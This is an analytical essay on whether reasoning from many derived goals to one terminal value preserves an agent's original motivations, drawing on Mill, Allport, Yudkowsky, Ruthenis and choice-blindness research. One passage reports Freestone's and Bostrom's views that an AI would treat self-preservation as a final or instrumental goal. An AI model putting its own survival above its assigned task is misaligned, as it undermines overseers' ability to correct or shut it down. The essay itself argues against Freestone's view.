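# Extrapolating derived goals into a single terminal value: what is preserved and what is lost

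## What derived goals and terminal values are, and four tests of preservation

People, and any other agents able to reason about themselves, begin with many particular goals, such as keeping away from dangerous animals or doing a job properly. On reflection, an agent may conclude that several of these goals served something more general, and may then pursue that instead. In an invented example, an agent that avoids predators notices that it also keeps back from cliff edges and refuses rotten meat, and concludes that it was avoiding death all along. Later it asks why not dying is good, decides that the point is for people to live well, and finally comes to value human prosperity. Extrapolation is the whole process of reasoning from such starting goals to a more general value. This report asks whether the final value is faithful to the motivations the agent meant it to reconstruct.

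Moral philosophers have long asked versions of this question. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), had to explain how people can want virtue or money for its own sake if happiness is the only thing they ultimately want. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), asked whether the many rules of ordinary morality rest on a single utilitarian principle. Reflective equilibrium is John Rawls's term for the state a person reaches after adjusting their particular judgements and general principles to fit each other. An idealised preference is what a person would want under improved conditions, such as full information and clear reasoning. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, whose formulas Murphy (1999) quotes, built theories of rational desire and of a person's good on that idea.

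Since 2022, other writers have approached the same question through theories of how minds form values. Thane Ruthenis's *Value Formation* (2022) describes value compilation, the merging of many context-bound goals into fewer general ones. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes how an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Both focus mainly on AI systems, though many of their examples are about people.

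### Terminal, instrumental and derived

A terminal value is something an agent values for its own sake rather than as a means. One way to look for terminal values is to keep asking "why?". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), helping people is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that is good, perhaps, because it pleases them. Eventually the only answer left is that the thing just is good. The encyclopedia is about what really has value, whereas a terminal value here is only what some agent treats as an end. Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* warns against conflating the two. An agent could be perfectly faithful to its old motivations and wrong about what is good, or the reverse.

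An instrumental goal is one that an agent holds only because it believes the goal leads to something else, and that it drops when it stops believing this. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). Someone who wants chocolate decides to drive to the supermarket, so they put their car keys in their pocket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, they take the keys out again. They still want chocolate as much as before, and would accept a chocolate pizza instead, but they no longer want to have the keys.

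Yudkowsky also states the distinction mathematically. A utility function scores outcomes, such as 1 if a sister with pneumonia lives and 0 if she dies. A separate function gives the probability of each outcome for each action, so that she lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over the outcomes, of utility times probability. Giving penicillin scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it scores 0.3. If her brother comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, and the two probabilities swap, the expected utilities swap too. He will then fight to keep the drug from her, although his utility function has not changed. Terminal values are in the utility function, while instrumental values depend on the probabilities and therefore on beliefs.

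A derived goal is one that an agent has because pursuing it once served something else, whether or not the agent knows what. This definition concerns the goal's history, while the definitions of instrumental and terminal goals concern the agent's present state of mind, so a derived goal can now be instrumental, terminal or both. As an example of a desire that is both, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep.

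That overlap is why a derived goal may not lapse. If the goal does not depend on a belief about consequences, correcting the belief will not remove it. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, collected examples such as a man who went to sea to earn a living, became a wealthy banker and still craves the sea, or a workman who cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job although careful work now costs him money. Allport wrote of the tie between such motives and their origins that "Whatever bond remains, is historical, not functional." Mill had said something similar about money, which people first want for what it buys and then, in many cases, want more to possess than to spend. Mill added that the money has become part of the person's happiness, which makes the change look small because the miser still wants happiness. G. E. Moore rejected this in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia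 Ethica* (1903), arguing that coins are neither a pleasant feeling nor part of one, and that Mill had relabelled a means as part of the end. Since Mill defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, Moore's objection is hard to answer, and the miser seems to have acquired a new end.

Everyday examples prove little, because a sceptic can suppose that the banker gets some hidden benefit from the sea. Animal experiments can rule out at least the obvious benefit. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes one in which Parkinson and colleagues taught rats that a visual cue came before sugar water, then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats sick. The rats still pressed a lever that produced the cue but no food, so they were not working for the sugar. In a related experiment by Rescorla, a tone that had only ever come before the cue, never directly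 before food, still produced a response after the food had lost its value, even though the cue itself no longer produced one. The response to the tone was a conditioned reaction rather than work for a reward, so it is weaker evidence about goals, but it suggests that distance from the origin can make a response more independent of it.

Predator avoidance, the starting point of the running example, can persist long after the predators are gone. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey, 2022) reports that populations of California ground squirrels that evolved without snakes kept their anti-snake behaviours, to some degree, for 70,000 to 300,000 years. Some of these squirrels are wary of sticks that look a little like snakes, although their resistance to venom has declined. Such behaviour does not always persist. *Overcoming the phantoms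 of the past*, a study of island pit vipers, cites kangaroos and wallabies that apparently lost their antipredator behaviour quickly once every predator had gone, but not when only one or two had. Inherited behaviour also differs from a goal that an individual could reconsider.

So when the agent in the example says that it was avoiding death all along, it may be right about its past but wrong about what it wants now. Introspection is a poor guide here. Yudkowsky observes that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel like different kinds of belief, although the first is plainly a means for most people who hold it. *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry by JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek, leaves open whether people even have two separate sets of values.

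### The moves within an extrapolation

The reasoning from predators to prosperity contains four moves. First, the agent generalises from its responses to wolves, cliffs and rotten meat to a single purpose they supposedly share, which is avoiding death. Second, it replaces the original goals with that purpose. An agent that has only learned what its fear of wolves was for will still back away from a wolf behind thick glass, whereas one that has replaced the fear with the purpose can walk up and have a look.

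After that, the agent widens its concern from its own life to everybody's. In the example, its goal also changes from survival to prosperity, which requires more, since a population can survive in misery. Finally, the agent reduces its remaining values to a single one. It presumably cared about things besides safety, such as its friends or music, and if prosperity is what matters, these now count only as far as they contribute to it.

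Each move can succeed or fail without the others. An agent may be right that its fear of snakes served survival and still have no reason to give the fear up, either because it has come to care about avoiding snakes or because the fear works faster than a calculation of risk. Another agent may wrongly decide that its purpose was to avoid pain. It will still run from wolves, so it may not notice the error for years, and the error will affect its choices only in cases such as the offer of a painless death. A person can extend her concern from her own survival to everyone's and still love music for its own sake, which is widening without reduction. Mill's miser is an example of reduction without widening if money displaces all his other interests.

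### Four tests

Whether a move preserves anything depends on what we check for. The four tests below are provisional, not an established standard.

A new value passes the agreement test, the easiest of the four to apply, if it gives the same verdicts as the old goals in familiar cases. Suppose the old goal is to get away from predators, and a wolf appears at the edge of the camp. "Avoid death" passes because the agent should still run. "Promote human prosperity" fails if the wolf is heading for two strangers whom the agent could save by standing its ground and shouting, since the old goal made no exception for saving strangers.

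A new value passes the transfer test if it leads to the same verdicts in new cases that the holder of the old goals would reach. An agent that meets its first crocodile will keep its distance whether it is avoiding predators or avoiding death, so "avoid death" passes in this case. But suppose doctors offer to keep the agent alive and permanently unconscious for a thousand years. "Avoid death" favours accepting. An agent that only ever wanted to escape wolves, cliffs and bad meat would very likely see no value in the offer, in which case "avoid death" fails the test.

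Passing the agreement test is weak evidence about transfer, because values that agree on ordinary cases can disagree on extreme ones. Scott Alexander (2018) illustrates this with surveys of happiness in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*. Scandinavian countries rank highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries rank highest when they ask how much positive emotion people feel. Two people could learn the word "happy" from the same ordinary examples, one taking it to mean a high life rating and the other positive emotion, and agree on nearly every question that comes up. Both would call Costa Rica happier than North Korea, but they would disagree about Costa Rica and Finland. Alexander thinks moral theories behave the same way, agreeing on theft and charity but differing wildly on what to do with unlimited power. The old goals in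 the running example fit "avoid death", "avoid pain" and "avoid injury" about equally well, so the agent can't tell from a good fit which of these to apply in unfamiliar situations. The transfer test may also have no answer. Alexander reports finding both of two opposite conclusions repugnant in extreme cases, and someone in that position may have no settled verdict for a new value to match.

The object test asks whether the new value is still concern for the same thing and the same beneficiaries. A value can fail this test even if it gives the right verdict in every case. If a mother decides that her rules about coats and bedtimes were for her son's health, and from then on attends to his health directly, her new value passes because he is still the one she cares about. Yudkowsky discusses a philosopher who goes further and claims that the mother really wants her own happiness, which comes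 from believing that her son is doing well. That reconstruction fails because, if it were correct, she would be indifferent between a future in which he thrives and one in which she falsely believes that he does, and she would be unlikely to die pushing him out of the path of a truck.

Motives raise the same problem. In a case of Michael Stocker's, retold in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue ethics* (1998), a patient thanks a friend for visiting the hospital and hears that it was nothing, since morality obviously required it. The visit took place, so agreement on what to do is perfect, but the patient has reason to feel that the visitor's concern was for morality. Stocker (1976) argued in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories* that such theories split what people value from what moves them. The Australian Academy of the Humanities notes that many consequentialists,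 who judge acts by their results, have responded. A familiar reply is that a moral theory can set the standard for a good life without being what the visitor has in mind. That would defend the theory, but not an extrapolation in which the agent really has replaced concern for the friend with concern for the principle.

A new value passes the endorsement test if the person who held the old goals would, understanding the change, accept it as their own. A campaigner who wants guns banned to reduce crime might realise, as in one of Yudkowsky's examples, that she wants less crime for the sake of human lives. Her earlier self would probably say that this was obvious. Ruthenis describes a harder case, in which a boy from a wealthy home loves expensive cars and silk pillows. As a grown man he concludes that he valued high-status objects, and he cheerfully exchanges the cars and pillows for yachts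 and champagne. Ruthenis remarks that the exchange would make no sense to his childhood self. The new value therefore appears to fail the test, though a defender of the man could answer that a child does not understand status and so cannot meet the condition of understanding the change.

Theorists disagree about which of these tests matters most. Ngo treats systematisation as a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, the preservation of existing values and goals, and he thinks that people who become utilitarians care far more about simplicity. Such people can accept many failures of agreement in exchange for a clear principle. For Stocker, a theory that gets the acts right but the object of concern wrong loses something essential to friendship. In Railton's account of a person's good, the endorsement that counts comes from a fully informed version of the person, who may overrule the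 one who held the old goals. The choice of test matters a great deal in the running example. Going from predators to death scores high on agreement and may well win endorsement. Going on to human prosperity fails the object test, because it changes both what the agent cares about and whom it cares for.

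## What a derived goal was originally for, and how people try to find out

An agent that wants to stay faithful to its original motivation has to know what that motivation was, and for predator avoidance at least three answers are correct. Natural selection favoured animals that fled from predators because they left more offspring, so fleeing was for reproduction. Fleeing also kept each animal alive, so it was for survival. The animal itself was afraid of the particular wolf in front of it and wanted to get away, which didn't require any idea of death and certainly didn't involve any idea of genes.

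### Reproduction, survival and fear

All three answers usually favour running away, but they can conflict. When a fox comes near the nest of a killdeer, a North American plover, the bird flutters along the ground as if it had a broken wing, and the fox follows it away from the chicks. The display helps the bird reproduce but puts its survival at risk. Here are three cases the agent in the running example might meet.

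| Case | If the goal was reproduction | If it was survival | If it was getting away from the feared thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wolf stands behind thick glass | No reason to move | No reason to move | Get away |
| A gas with no smell is leaking into the agent's cave | Leave | Leave | No reason to move |
| A wolf approaches an agent who is too old to have children and has no relatives | No reason to run | Run | Run |

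"Avoid death" matches the survival column in every row. An agent that adopts it will leave the cave once it learns about the gas, but will no longer back away from the glass. The new goal preserves the fear's function but not the fear itself. Fear of a wolf is also easy to mistake for a desire to stop being afraid, but an agent that only wanted the feeling to end could take a sedative and stay where it was.

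Yudkowsky argues in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) that no human being has ever had reproduction as a motivation, even though it explains the other two. He agrees that natural selection selects only for inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies of an organism's genes that it passes on itself or helps its relatives to pass on. Survival matters only as far as it contributes to this, so natural selection would not favor an animal with steel skin if it reproduced 1% less. But nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and people invented condoms, which let them enjoy sex without reproducing.

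Yudkowsky thinks a creature could in principle want only fitness. It would not need a separate drive to eat, because it would know that starving creatures have no young, and it would stop eating sweets once they reduced its fitness. Evolution did not produce such a creature because the ability to plan came late. For millions of years, animals could not foresee that fat eaten in autumn would mean offspring the following summer, so selection had to work through immediate rewards, such as the taste of fat. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of what they already found rewarding. Yudkowsky describes this as one goal splitting into many desires.

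The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, called organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". If human taste maximized fitness, people who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

People don't want sex only as a means to fitness, because if they did, they would lose interest in it on learning that contraception defeats its evolutionary function. This counts against the view that organisms maximise fitness as well as their limited information allows, and that a taste for cheeseburgers is just a bad estimate of what fitness requires. Another problem with that view is that it fits people whatever they do, including a couple who have six children and a couple who use contraception all their lives. The later post *Humans aren't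 fitness maximizers* treats it as uncontroversial, or nearly so, that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value.

So an agent that learns why its fear evolved, and then takes up fitness as its goal, has not recovered a motivation. It has adopted a new one on the strength of a biological explanation. (Whether such explanations also cast doubt on moral beliefs is a separate question, about truth rather than faithfulness.)

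Jamie Freestone takes nearly the opposite view in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that every apparent goal in nature derives from self-perpetuation. One example is the Hawaiian bobtail squid, whose light organ contains bacteria that glow about as brightly as the night sky, so that predators swimming below don't see the squid as a dark shape. The squid feeds the bacteria sugar. Each bacterium constantly releases a little of a signalling chemical and glows only when the chemical around it is concentrated enough to indicate a crowd, which normally means it is inside a squid. In open water, where glowing would expose them to predators, the bacteria stay dark. Freestone thinks it would be backwards to treat self-perpetuation as a by-product of this machinery. He also gives self-perpetuation priority over any other goal, because nothing can pursue a goal without continuing to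 exist.

Freestone writes mainly about AI. Nick Bostrom holds that an AI with a final goal, such as managing a schedule, would try to preserve itself as a means to that goal. Freestone reverses this, so that self-preservation is the final goal and the schedule matters only if it helps the AI survive. If that were also true of living things, the agent in the running example would have been right to conclude that it was avoiding death all along.

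The argument does not support that conclusion. Freestone describes the squid and its bacteria both as maintaining their energy intake and as copying their genes, but an animal may have to choose between staying alive and reproducing, as the killdeer shows. Survival can also be a precondition for an activity without being its purpose, just as a composer has to breathe to write a symphony but does not write it in order to breathe. Freestone admits that the central claim is tautological, and mentions parasites so virulent that they wipe out both their hosts and themselves. The argument does support the weaker claim that behaviour which destroys its bearers tends to disappear. This is a good reason to expect the goals of existing animals to be broadly compatible with survival, but it gives the agent no reason to think that survival was what it wanted.

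### Motives that outlive their source

A goal can also become independent of its original purpose within one lifetime, which Allport called functional autonomy. Mill had already used much the same mechanism to explain why people love virtue. He thought people originally want virtue only because it brings pleasure or, especially, protects them from pain. Through long association with those benefits, they come to want it for itself, as they do money, power and fame. Mill thought money has no more natural appeal than a heap of glittering pebbles, but that power and fame are at least a little pleasant from the start.

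Mill approves of this change. Life would be poor, he writes, if people could take pleasure only in the things that pleased them at first. He is sure that virtue became desirable through its connection with pleasure, but he does not advise anyone to trace it back and pursue pleasure directly. He thinks someone who loves virtue only for its results is not in the state of mind most conducive to the general happiness. He is less approving of acquired desires for money or power, since they often make people harmful to those around them. So even a philosopher who believes in a single ultimate end can have reasons to keep a derived goal as an end in itself.

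Allport's example of a reluctant mother shows what can be lost by tracing a goal back to its original purpose. At first she looks after her baby because she fears the law and the neighbours' criticism, or hopes for support in her old age. As she cares for the child, she comes to love him. Years later he is a criminal who drains her money, and the neighbours blame her for indulging him, but she sticks by him. If she correctly concluded that she had originally looked after him for her reputation and security, and then adopted those as her real values, she would drop him. According to the argument from functional autonomy, her care no longer depends on its source and has become a terminal value, so replacing it with the source would discard something she values and restore something she may no longer care about.

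*The psychology of ultimate values* (Rigoli, 2021) models one way a means could turn into an end. Basic values are experiences that people find rewarding or punishing without learning to, such as food, pain and social esteem. An ultimate value is a general rule or goal that someone selects because following it brings basic values in many situations, and then pursues for itself. In Rigoli's illustration, Alexander the Great considers conquest, philosophy and luxury. Pursuing conquest means charging the enemy on the battlefield (0.9 probability of reward), motivating the nobles in the palace (0.4) and parading in the agora (0.9). Pursuing luxury means fleeing (0.2), drinking (0.6) and courting women (0.3).

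If Alexander expected to be in each place equally often, conquest would average (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.9) / 3 ≈ 0.73 and luxury (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 3 ≈ 0.37. Philosophy also averages about 0.37, so he picks conquest unless he started with a strong leaning towards one of the others. He then keeps motivating the nobles even in the palace, where drinking would be more rewarding. Anyone who traced his ambition back to the pleasures that produced it would wrongly predict that he drinks there. The numbers are invented, so the model shows only that the process is coherent, not that it happened to Alexander or happens to anyone else.

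However, behaviour often outlives its source without anybody valuing it, and Allport's own evidence includes many examples. Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries into a film, on rats' ears twice, four days apart. A month after the first treatment, the ears showed no trace of irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning them far more than untreated rats did. Animals whose nocturnal habits help them to avoid enemies may keep the same rhythm in a laboratory with constant light and temperature. Allport also includes tics, stammers and phobias, such as that of the writer W. E. Leonard, who was terrified of going far from home. Leonard traced his phobia to a fright from a locomotive in early childhood, but knowing this did not cure him. It would be odd to say that staying near home had become one of his terminal values.

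Mill's distinction between will and desire describes such cases. People can keep doing from habit what they no longer want, sometimes against their own deliberate preference, and he writes, "That which is the result of habit affords no presumption of being intrinsically good." Mill is discussing what is good rather than what people value, but the distinction applies to both. If a derived goal is only a habit, an agent loses nothing by dropping it once its source is gone.

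The psychologist William McDougall raised a related objection. If practised activities turned into motives, then walking and dressing, which adults have practised to perfection, ought to be very strong motives, yet people normally walk or dress for some other reason. Allport amended the theory in response, saying that only unfinished skills drive people. A child who is learning to walk does it for its own sake and an adult does not, while art, science and love can keep driving people because they are never complete. This explanation fits a musician or a craftsman well but fits Leonard badly, because his phobia was not a skill he was trying to perfect.

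A more useful way to tell a value from a habit is to ask whether the person would mind losing it. Leonard would presumably have accepted a painless cure at once. Allport's careful workman might well refuse a pill that made him content with careless work, and the mother would surely refuse one that ended her love for her son. By this standard, the agent's fear of wolves is a habit if the agent regards it as a nuisance, but a value if the agent has come to care about avoiding wolves.

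Some cases stay unclear even then. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. She sincerely rejects the rule that separates meat from dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "should I have meat or dairy?", and she still divides her days at sunset. Aronowitz argues that Masha still values aspects of her former life, because how she divides up her options affects what she does, and someone who asked "spicy or non-spicy?" might eat something else. A sceptic could call this a leftover habit of attention, which Masha might be glad to lose. Aronowitz answers that people, unlike ideal reasoners, cannot consider every possibility, so the distinctions they plan with are part of how they value things. If so, an agent that has officially replaced its fear of predators with a concern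 about death may keep some of the old goal as long as it still divides every landscape into cover and open ground.

### Asking "why is that important to you?"

People usually find out what a goal is for by asking its holder, though formal methods can infer goals from behaviour. Market researchers ask using a technique called laddering, which Reynolds and Gutman (1988) set out in detail in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*. The interviewer first asks a respondent how some products differ, for instance by having them name a way in which two of three wine coolers are alike but unlike the third. The respondent says which side of the difference they prefer. The interviewer then asks some version of "Why is that important to you?", and repeats the question for each answer, moving from attributes of the product to their consequences and finally to personal values. One woman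 explained that flavoured snack chips have a strong taste, so she eats less, so she doesn't get fat, so she has a better figure, which gives her self-esteem.

That is the same kind of climb as the one from predators to prosperity, and the published transcripts show how much help people may need with it. One respondent buys 12-ounce bottles and, when asked about the benefit, says it is just habit. The interviewer then asks why they wouldn't buy a 16-ounce bottle. The respondent explains that the drink gets warm before they can finish it, that throwing it away wastes money, and that they are in charge of the family budget. Reynolds and Gutman record the value at the top as responsibility to family. Another respondent sees no benefit in carbonation and likes it for "No particular reason". The interviewer waits silently until the respondent comes up with "crisp and refreshing". The respondent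 ends by describing the drink as a reward for finishing a chore.

Reynolds and Gutman think that such prompting helps people discover reasons they had not put into words. This is believable in the case of the bottle, since a dislike of warm, wasted drink would explain the choice. But that dislike would explain the choice completely, without any mention of the family. The transcripts fit equally well with people constructing an answer because the interviewer will not accept "habit" or "I just like it". One respondent drinks wine coolers at a friend's house just because they are there, so the interviewer asks why the friends serve them. The respondent guesses that the friends want to impress people, probably out of self-esteem. Self-esteem is then recorded as the top value on the ladder, although it is only a guess about somebody else.

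The way interviewers and analysts handle the answers adds to the problem. Reynolds and Gutman advise interviewers to abandon a line of questioning that has stopped moving upwards, or return to it later, because time is limited. That is sensible for planning an advertising campaign, but a person whose reasons really do stop at "I just enjoy it" may have reached a terminal value, and interviewers following this advice would treat the interview as stuck. Analysts also combine many people's ladders into one map. If enough respondents link A to B, B to C, and C to D, the map contains a chain from A to D, even if no individual gave the whole chain.

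Laddering assumes that goals form a hierarchy, in which A can be a means to B or B a means to A, but not both. Van Rekom and Wierenga point out in *Means-End Relations* (2002) that laddering interviews cannot test this assumption, because the interviewer only asks for the next step up. To test it, they first interviewed 20 Dutch students about their choice of employer, using laddering, and took the eleven goals that had come up most often as ends, including "feel fine" and "personal development". They then posted a questionnaire to 1,000 students. For each of the 55 pairs of goals, it had separate questions about whether the first goal led to the second and whether the second led to the first. 136 students completed all of these questions.

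In a strict hierarchy, a student who says that A leads to B should be less likely to say that B leads to A. Van Rekom and Wierenga measured this for each student with a number ρ. The odds that a student says B leads to A are exp(ρ) times as high if the student has said A leads to B as they are if the student has denied it, so a hierarchy implies a negative ρ. The calculation adjusts for some goals attracting more links than others. Among the 126 students for whom they could estimate ρ, the average was 1.20, so a link in one direction multiplied the odds of a link in the other by about 3.3. ρ varied widely, with 56% of the students above zero and 36% below, but a pooled test gave strong evidence of an overall tendency towards two-way links (p = 0.001). A second study, of employees at a software company, also suggested this tendency.

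This does not prove that people have no hierarchy of values. Feeling fine and developing as a person can each help bring about the other, and a student could say so while caring about only one of them for its own sake. The eleven goals also came from near the top of the ladders. Two-way links are probably rarer lower down, because a concrete choice such as buying smaller bottles is seldom the reason for a broader goal such as looking after one's family. But an extrapolation takes its terminal value from the top of the ladder. If a student wants to develop in order to feel fine and wants to feel fine in order to develop, the last goal the student names may depend on where the interviewer's questions started and when they stopped.

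Phillips and Reynolds (2009) defend laddering in *A hard look at hard laddering*, arguing that the results are clearer when researchers respect the method's basic assumptions. They also call for more work to validate both "hard" laddering, which makes the respondent complete one ladder at a time with each answer more abstract than the last, and the looser "soft" kind. An agent that means to replace its goals with whatever is at the top of the ladder needs much more validation than a marketer, who may need little if the resulting advertisements sell the product.

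### When giving reasons changes the goal

Asking people why they prefer something can also change what they prefer. In *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1993) had students evaluate two types of poster, reproductions of paintings and humorous posters, and choose one to take home. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked the posters. Of these students, 36% chose a humorous poster, compared with 5% of the others. Three weeks later, the students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice.

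Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who look for reasons focus on features that are easy to put into words, and it is easier to say why a joke is funny than why a painting is beautiful. The students then adjusted their preference to fit the reasons, and the original preference seems to have returned later. An agent asking what its fear of wolves was for could make the same mistake. "It keeps me alive" is easy to say and sounds like a good reason, but the agent may find it hard to describe what it cannot stand about a wolf at close quarters.

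Giving reasons does not always mislead people, since most of the students who gave reasons still took home a painting. The students were also choosing among posters they had only just seen, and in an earlier experiment Wilson, Kraft and Dunn (1989) found that explaining an attitude disrupted it mainly in people who knew little about its object. Allport's banker, who spent years at sea, may be a better judge of why he misses it than a student is of why she likes a poster.

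In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people in Sweden a survey on a clipboard that asked how far they agreed with moral statements. Some participants rated general principles and others rated topical issues. When a participant turned the page, a piece of paper carrying some of the statements came away and exposed reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism might now appear to have agreed that it should be forbidden to. The experimenters then asked participants to explain their answers, including the two whose statements had been reversed. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally at least once for the opposite of their original answer.

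This phenomenon, known as choice blindness, shows that a fluent, sincere-sounding justification is poor evidence that someone held the view before being asked to justify it. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether participants had real views. A participant may have had a real opinion, but trusted the page because it was in their own handwriting and justified what it said. Nearly a third of participants caught both reversals. The experiment also concerned ratings made a few minutes earlier, rather than the origin of a lifelong goal, about which people have other evidence, including memories and years of watching their own behaviour.

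Later experiments make the result more worrying for extrapolation. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) reversed some of 140 participants' answers about political issues, then asked them to rate the same issues again later in the session and after a week. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals. Their attitudes shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was still there a week later. It was considerably larger among those who had been asked to give supporting arguments. A second experiment, with 232 people, replicated the findings.

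This is a problem for the endorsement test, which depends on whether the holder of the old goals would accept the new value. An agent that has just explained to itself why it was pursuing human prosperity all along may endorse prosperity partly because it gave that explanation. Waiting may help, since the students with the posters seem to have returned to their first preferences within three weeks. But Strandberg and colleagues followed their participants for only a week, and it is unclear how long a change in political attitude, or in something as general as a terminal value, would last.

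Better questions may help more than waiting. *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (Petitmengin et al., 2013) repeated an earlier choice-blindness experiment in which people choose between photographs of faces, are secretly given the one they rejected, and explain why they prefer it. In the original experiment, people missed about 80% of the swaps. In the new one, an expert interviewer helped participants describe in detail how they had made some of their choices, and for those choices they detected 80% of the swaps. The descriptions may only have helped participants remember the face they chose, in which case the result is little evidence of insight into motives. But the interviewer's questions about how people chose didn't push them towards a more general value, unlike laddering questions about why a choice matters.

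## Generalising from several goals to one purpose

An agent often can't tell from memory or introspection what a goal was for, but it can look for a pattern across its goals. If it avoids both leopards and cliff edges, perhaps it does so for the same reason. Inferring that reason is a generalisation, and the agent can go wrong by settling on a purpose its goals never had, or by stopping at something that was only a means to what it wanted.

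### How two goals suggest a purpose

In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis gives an unusually explicit account of this step, which he calls conjunction. A goal in this model is a variable with a target value. Let *a* be the number of leopards within fifty metres of the agent and *b* the number of sheer drops within two metres, each with a target of zero. Each goal also has a strength, which is how much it influences the agent's choices and which grows as the variable moves away from its target. The agent initially has tendencies to act but doesn't know the goals behind them. It works out the variables and targets by observing what triggers each tendency and imagining what else would.

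The agent then looks for a third variable that depends on both *a* and *b* and stays within a narrow range while the two goals do their work. Its chance of dying that day, *d*, is one such variable. The agent supposes that keeping *d* low is the purpose of both goals, and it forms a new goal about *d* itself. (Whether it should then drop the old goals is a further question.)

In Ruthenis's model, the new goal has about the combined strength of the goals it generalises. Some invented numbers show when this works. Suppose each nearby leopard adds 2 percentage points to the chance of dying and each drop adds 1, so *a* leopards and *b* drops add *d* = 2*a* + *b* points. Suppose also that the agent's fear has a strength of 4 for each leopard and 2 for each drop. The combined strength is then 4*a* + 2*b* = 2*d*, so a single goal with a strength of 2 per percentage point of risk is as strong as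 the two fears together for any mixture of leopards and drops.

Now suppose the agent fears a drop as much as a leopard, with a strength of 4 for each. One leopard and two drops both give *d* = 2, but the combined strength is 4 for the leopard and 8 for the drops. No goal about *d* alone can reproduce both strengths, so an agent that adopts one will have to become calmer about drops or more frightened of leopards. The mismatch is also evidence against the proposed purpose. Many people are far more afraid of spiders than of cars, which is hard to explain if both fears are about dying.

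Ruthenis argues that an agent has reason to look for a common purpose behind its goals because a long list of separate goals takes too long to consult in an emergency and its items can work against one another. The list may also give no guidance in unfamiliar surroundings. For example, someone who has only absorbed the norms of one small culture would not know what to do in an alien civilisation, but someone who wants everybody's preferences satisfied could still make moral judgements there.

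The model fits fears better than most other motives. A commenter on *Value Formation* doubted that goals consist of keeping something close to a target. Love of music is a counterexample, since no amount of music satisfies a listener so fully that they lose interest. Other goals may have targets but affect no common variable, which leaves the agent nothing to combine. Ruthenis also grants that an agent can get the generalisation wrong, because it has to infer what its own tendencies are doing and cannot check the answer.

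### Several purposes fit the same goals

Avoiding leopards and cliffs lowers the agent's chance of dying, but it also reduces the pain the agent suffers and improves its chances of leaving descendants. The following comparison shows what the agent should do to serve each of these purposes in two familiar cases and three unfamiliar ones.

| Case | Avoid pain | Avoid one's own death | Leave surviving descendants |
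|---|---|---|---|
| A leopard is lying on the path | Turn back | Turn back | Turn back |
| The path runs along a crumbling cliff | Turn back | Turn back | Turn back |
| A young, childless agent has an illness that kills painlessly, and only a painful operation can cure it | Refuse the operation | Accept it | Accept it |
| Someone offers the same agent a delicious poison that kills painlessly | No objection | Refuse the poison | Refuse it |
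| An old agent can save its only child by dying painlessly | No objection | Refuse to die | Agree to die |

All three purposes pass the agreement test on leopards and cliffs, but no two agree on all the other cases. Seeing more leopards would not help to choose between them, because every encounter fits all three equally well. Three yes-or-no choices allow 2³ = 8 sets of answers, and an agent could give any of them without ever having behaved differently near a leopard.

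Ruthenis accepts that several final values may be consistent with the same starting goals. Ruthenis thinks this is probably fine for people, because any of those values should represent their desires fairly, but that only some of the candidates might be safe for an AI. The claim about people is hard to accept given the table. "Avoid pain" and "avoid death" may represent a fear of leopards equally fairly, but a person who adopts "avoid pain" loses the reason to refuse the poison.

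One way to choose is to prefer the purpose that pursuing the goals affects most reliably. Ruthenis applies this idea to single tendencies. He argues that even if selection favoured a tendency for its distant effects, the tendency responds to something nearer, and the link between the two is noisy, so the agent will identify the nearer thing as the target. For example, a good chess player's moves aim at winning, whatever the player's reason for wanting to win. Applied to the table, the rule favours avoiding pain, since running from leopards affects how often the agent gets bitten much more reliably than it affects how many grandchildren it has. But running affects the distance to the leopard even more reliably. An agent that followed the rule strictly would conclude that it wanted to be far from leopards, and would never begin generalising towards human prosperity.

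The agent could also generalise from more of its goals. If it sits up all night with a sick child at some risk to its own health, "leave surviving descendants" starts to look like a more plausible purpose than "avoid one's own death". The answer then depends on which goals the agent counts as evidence. Ruthenis, with some hesitation, counts every tendency, including the habit of folding a blanket in a particular way, though weak habits count for little. Another agent with the same life might treat love for its child as unrelated to avoiding leopards, and so reach a different purpose.

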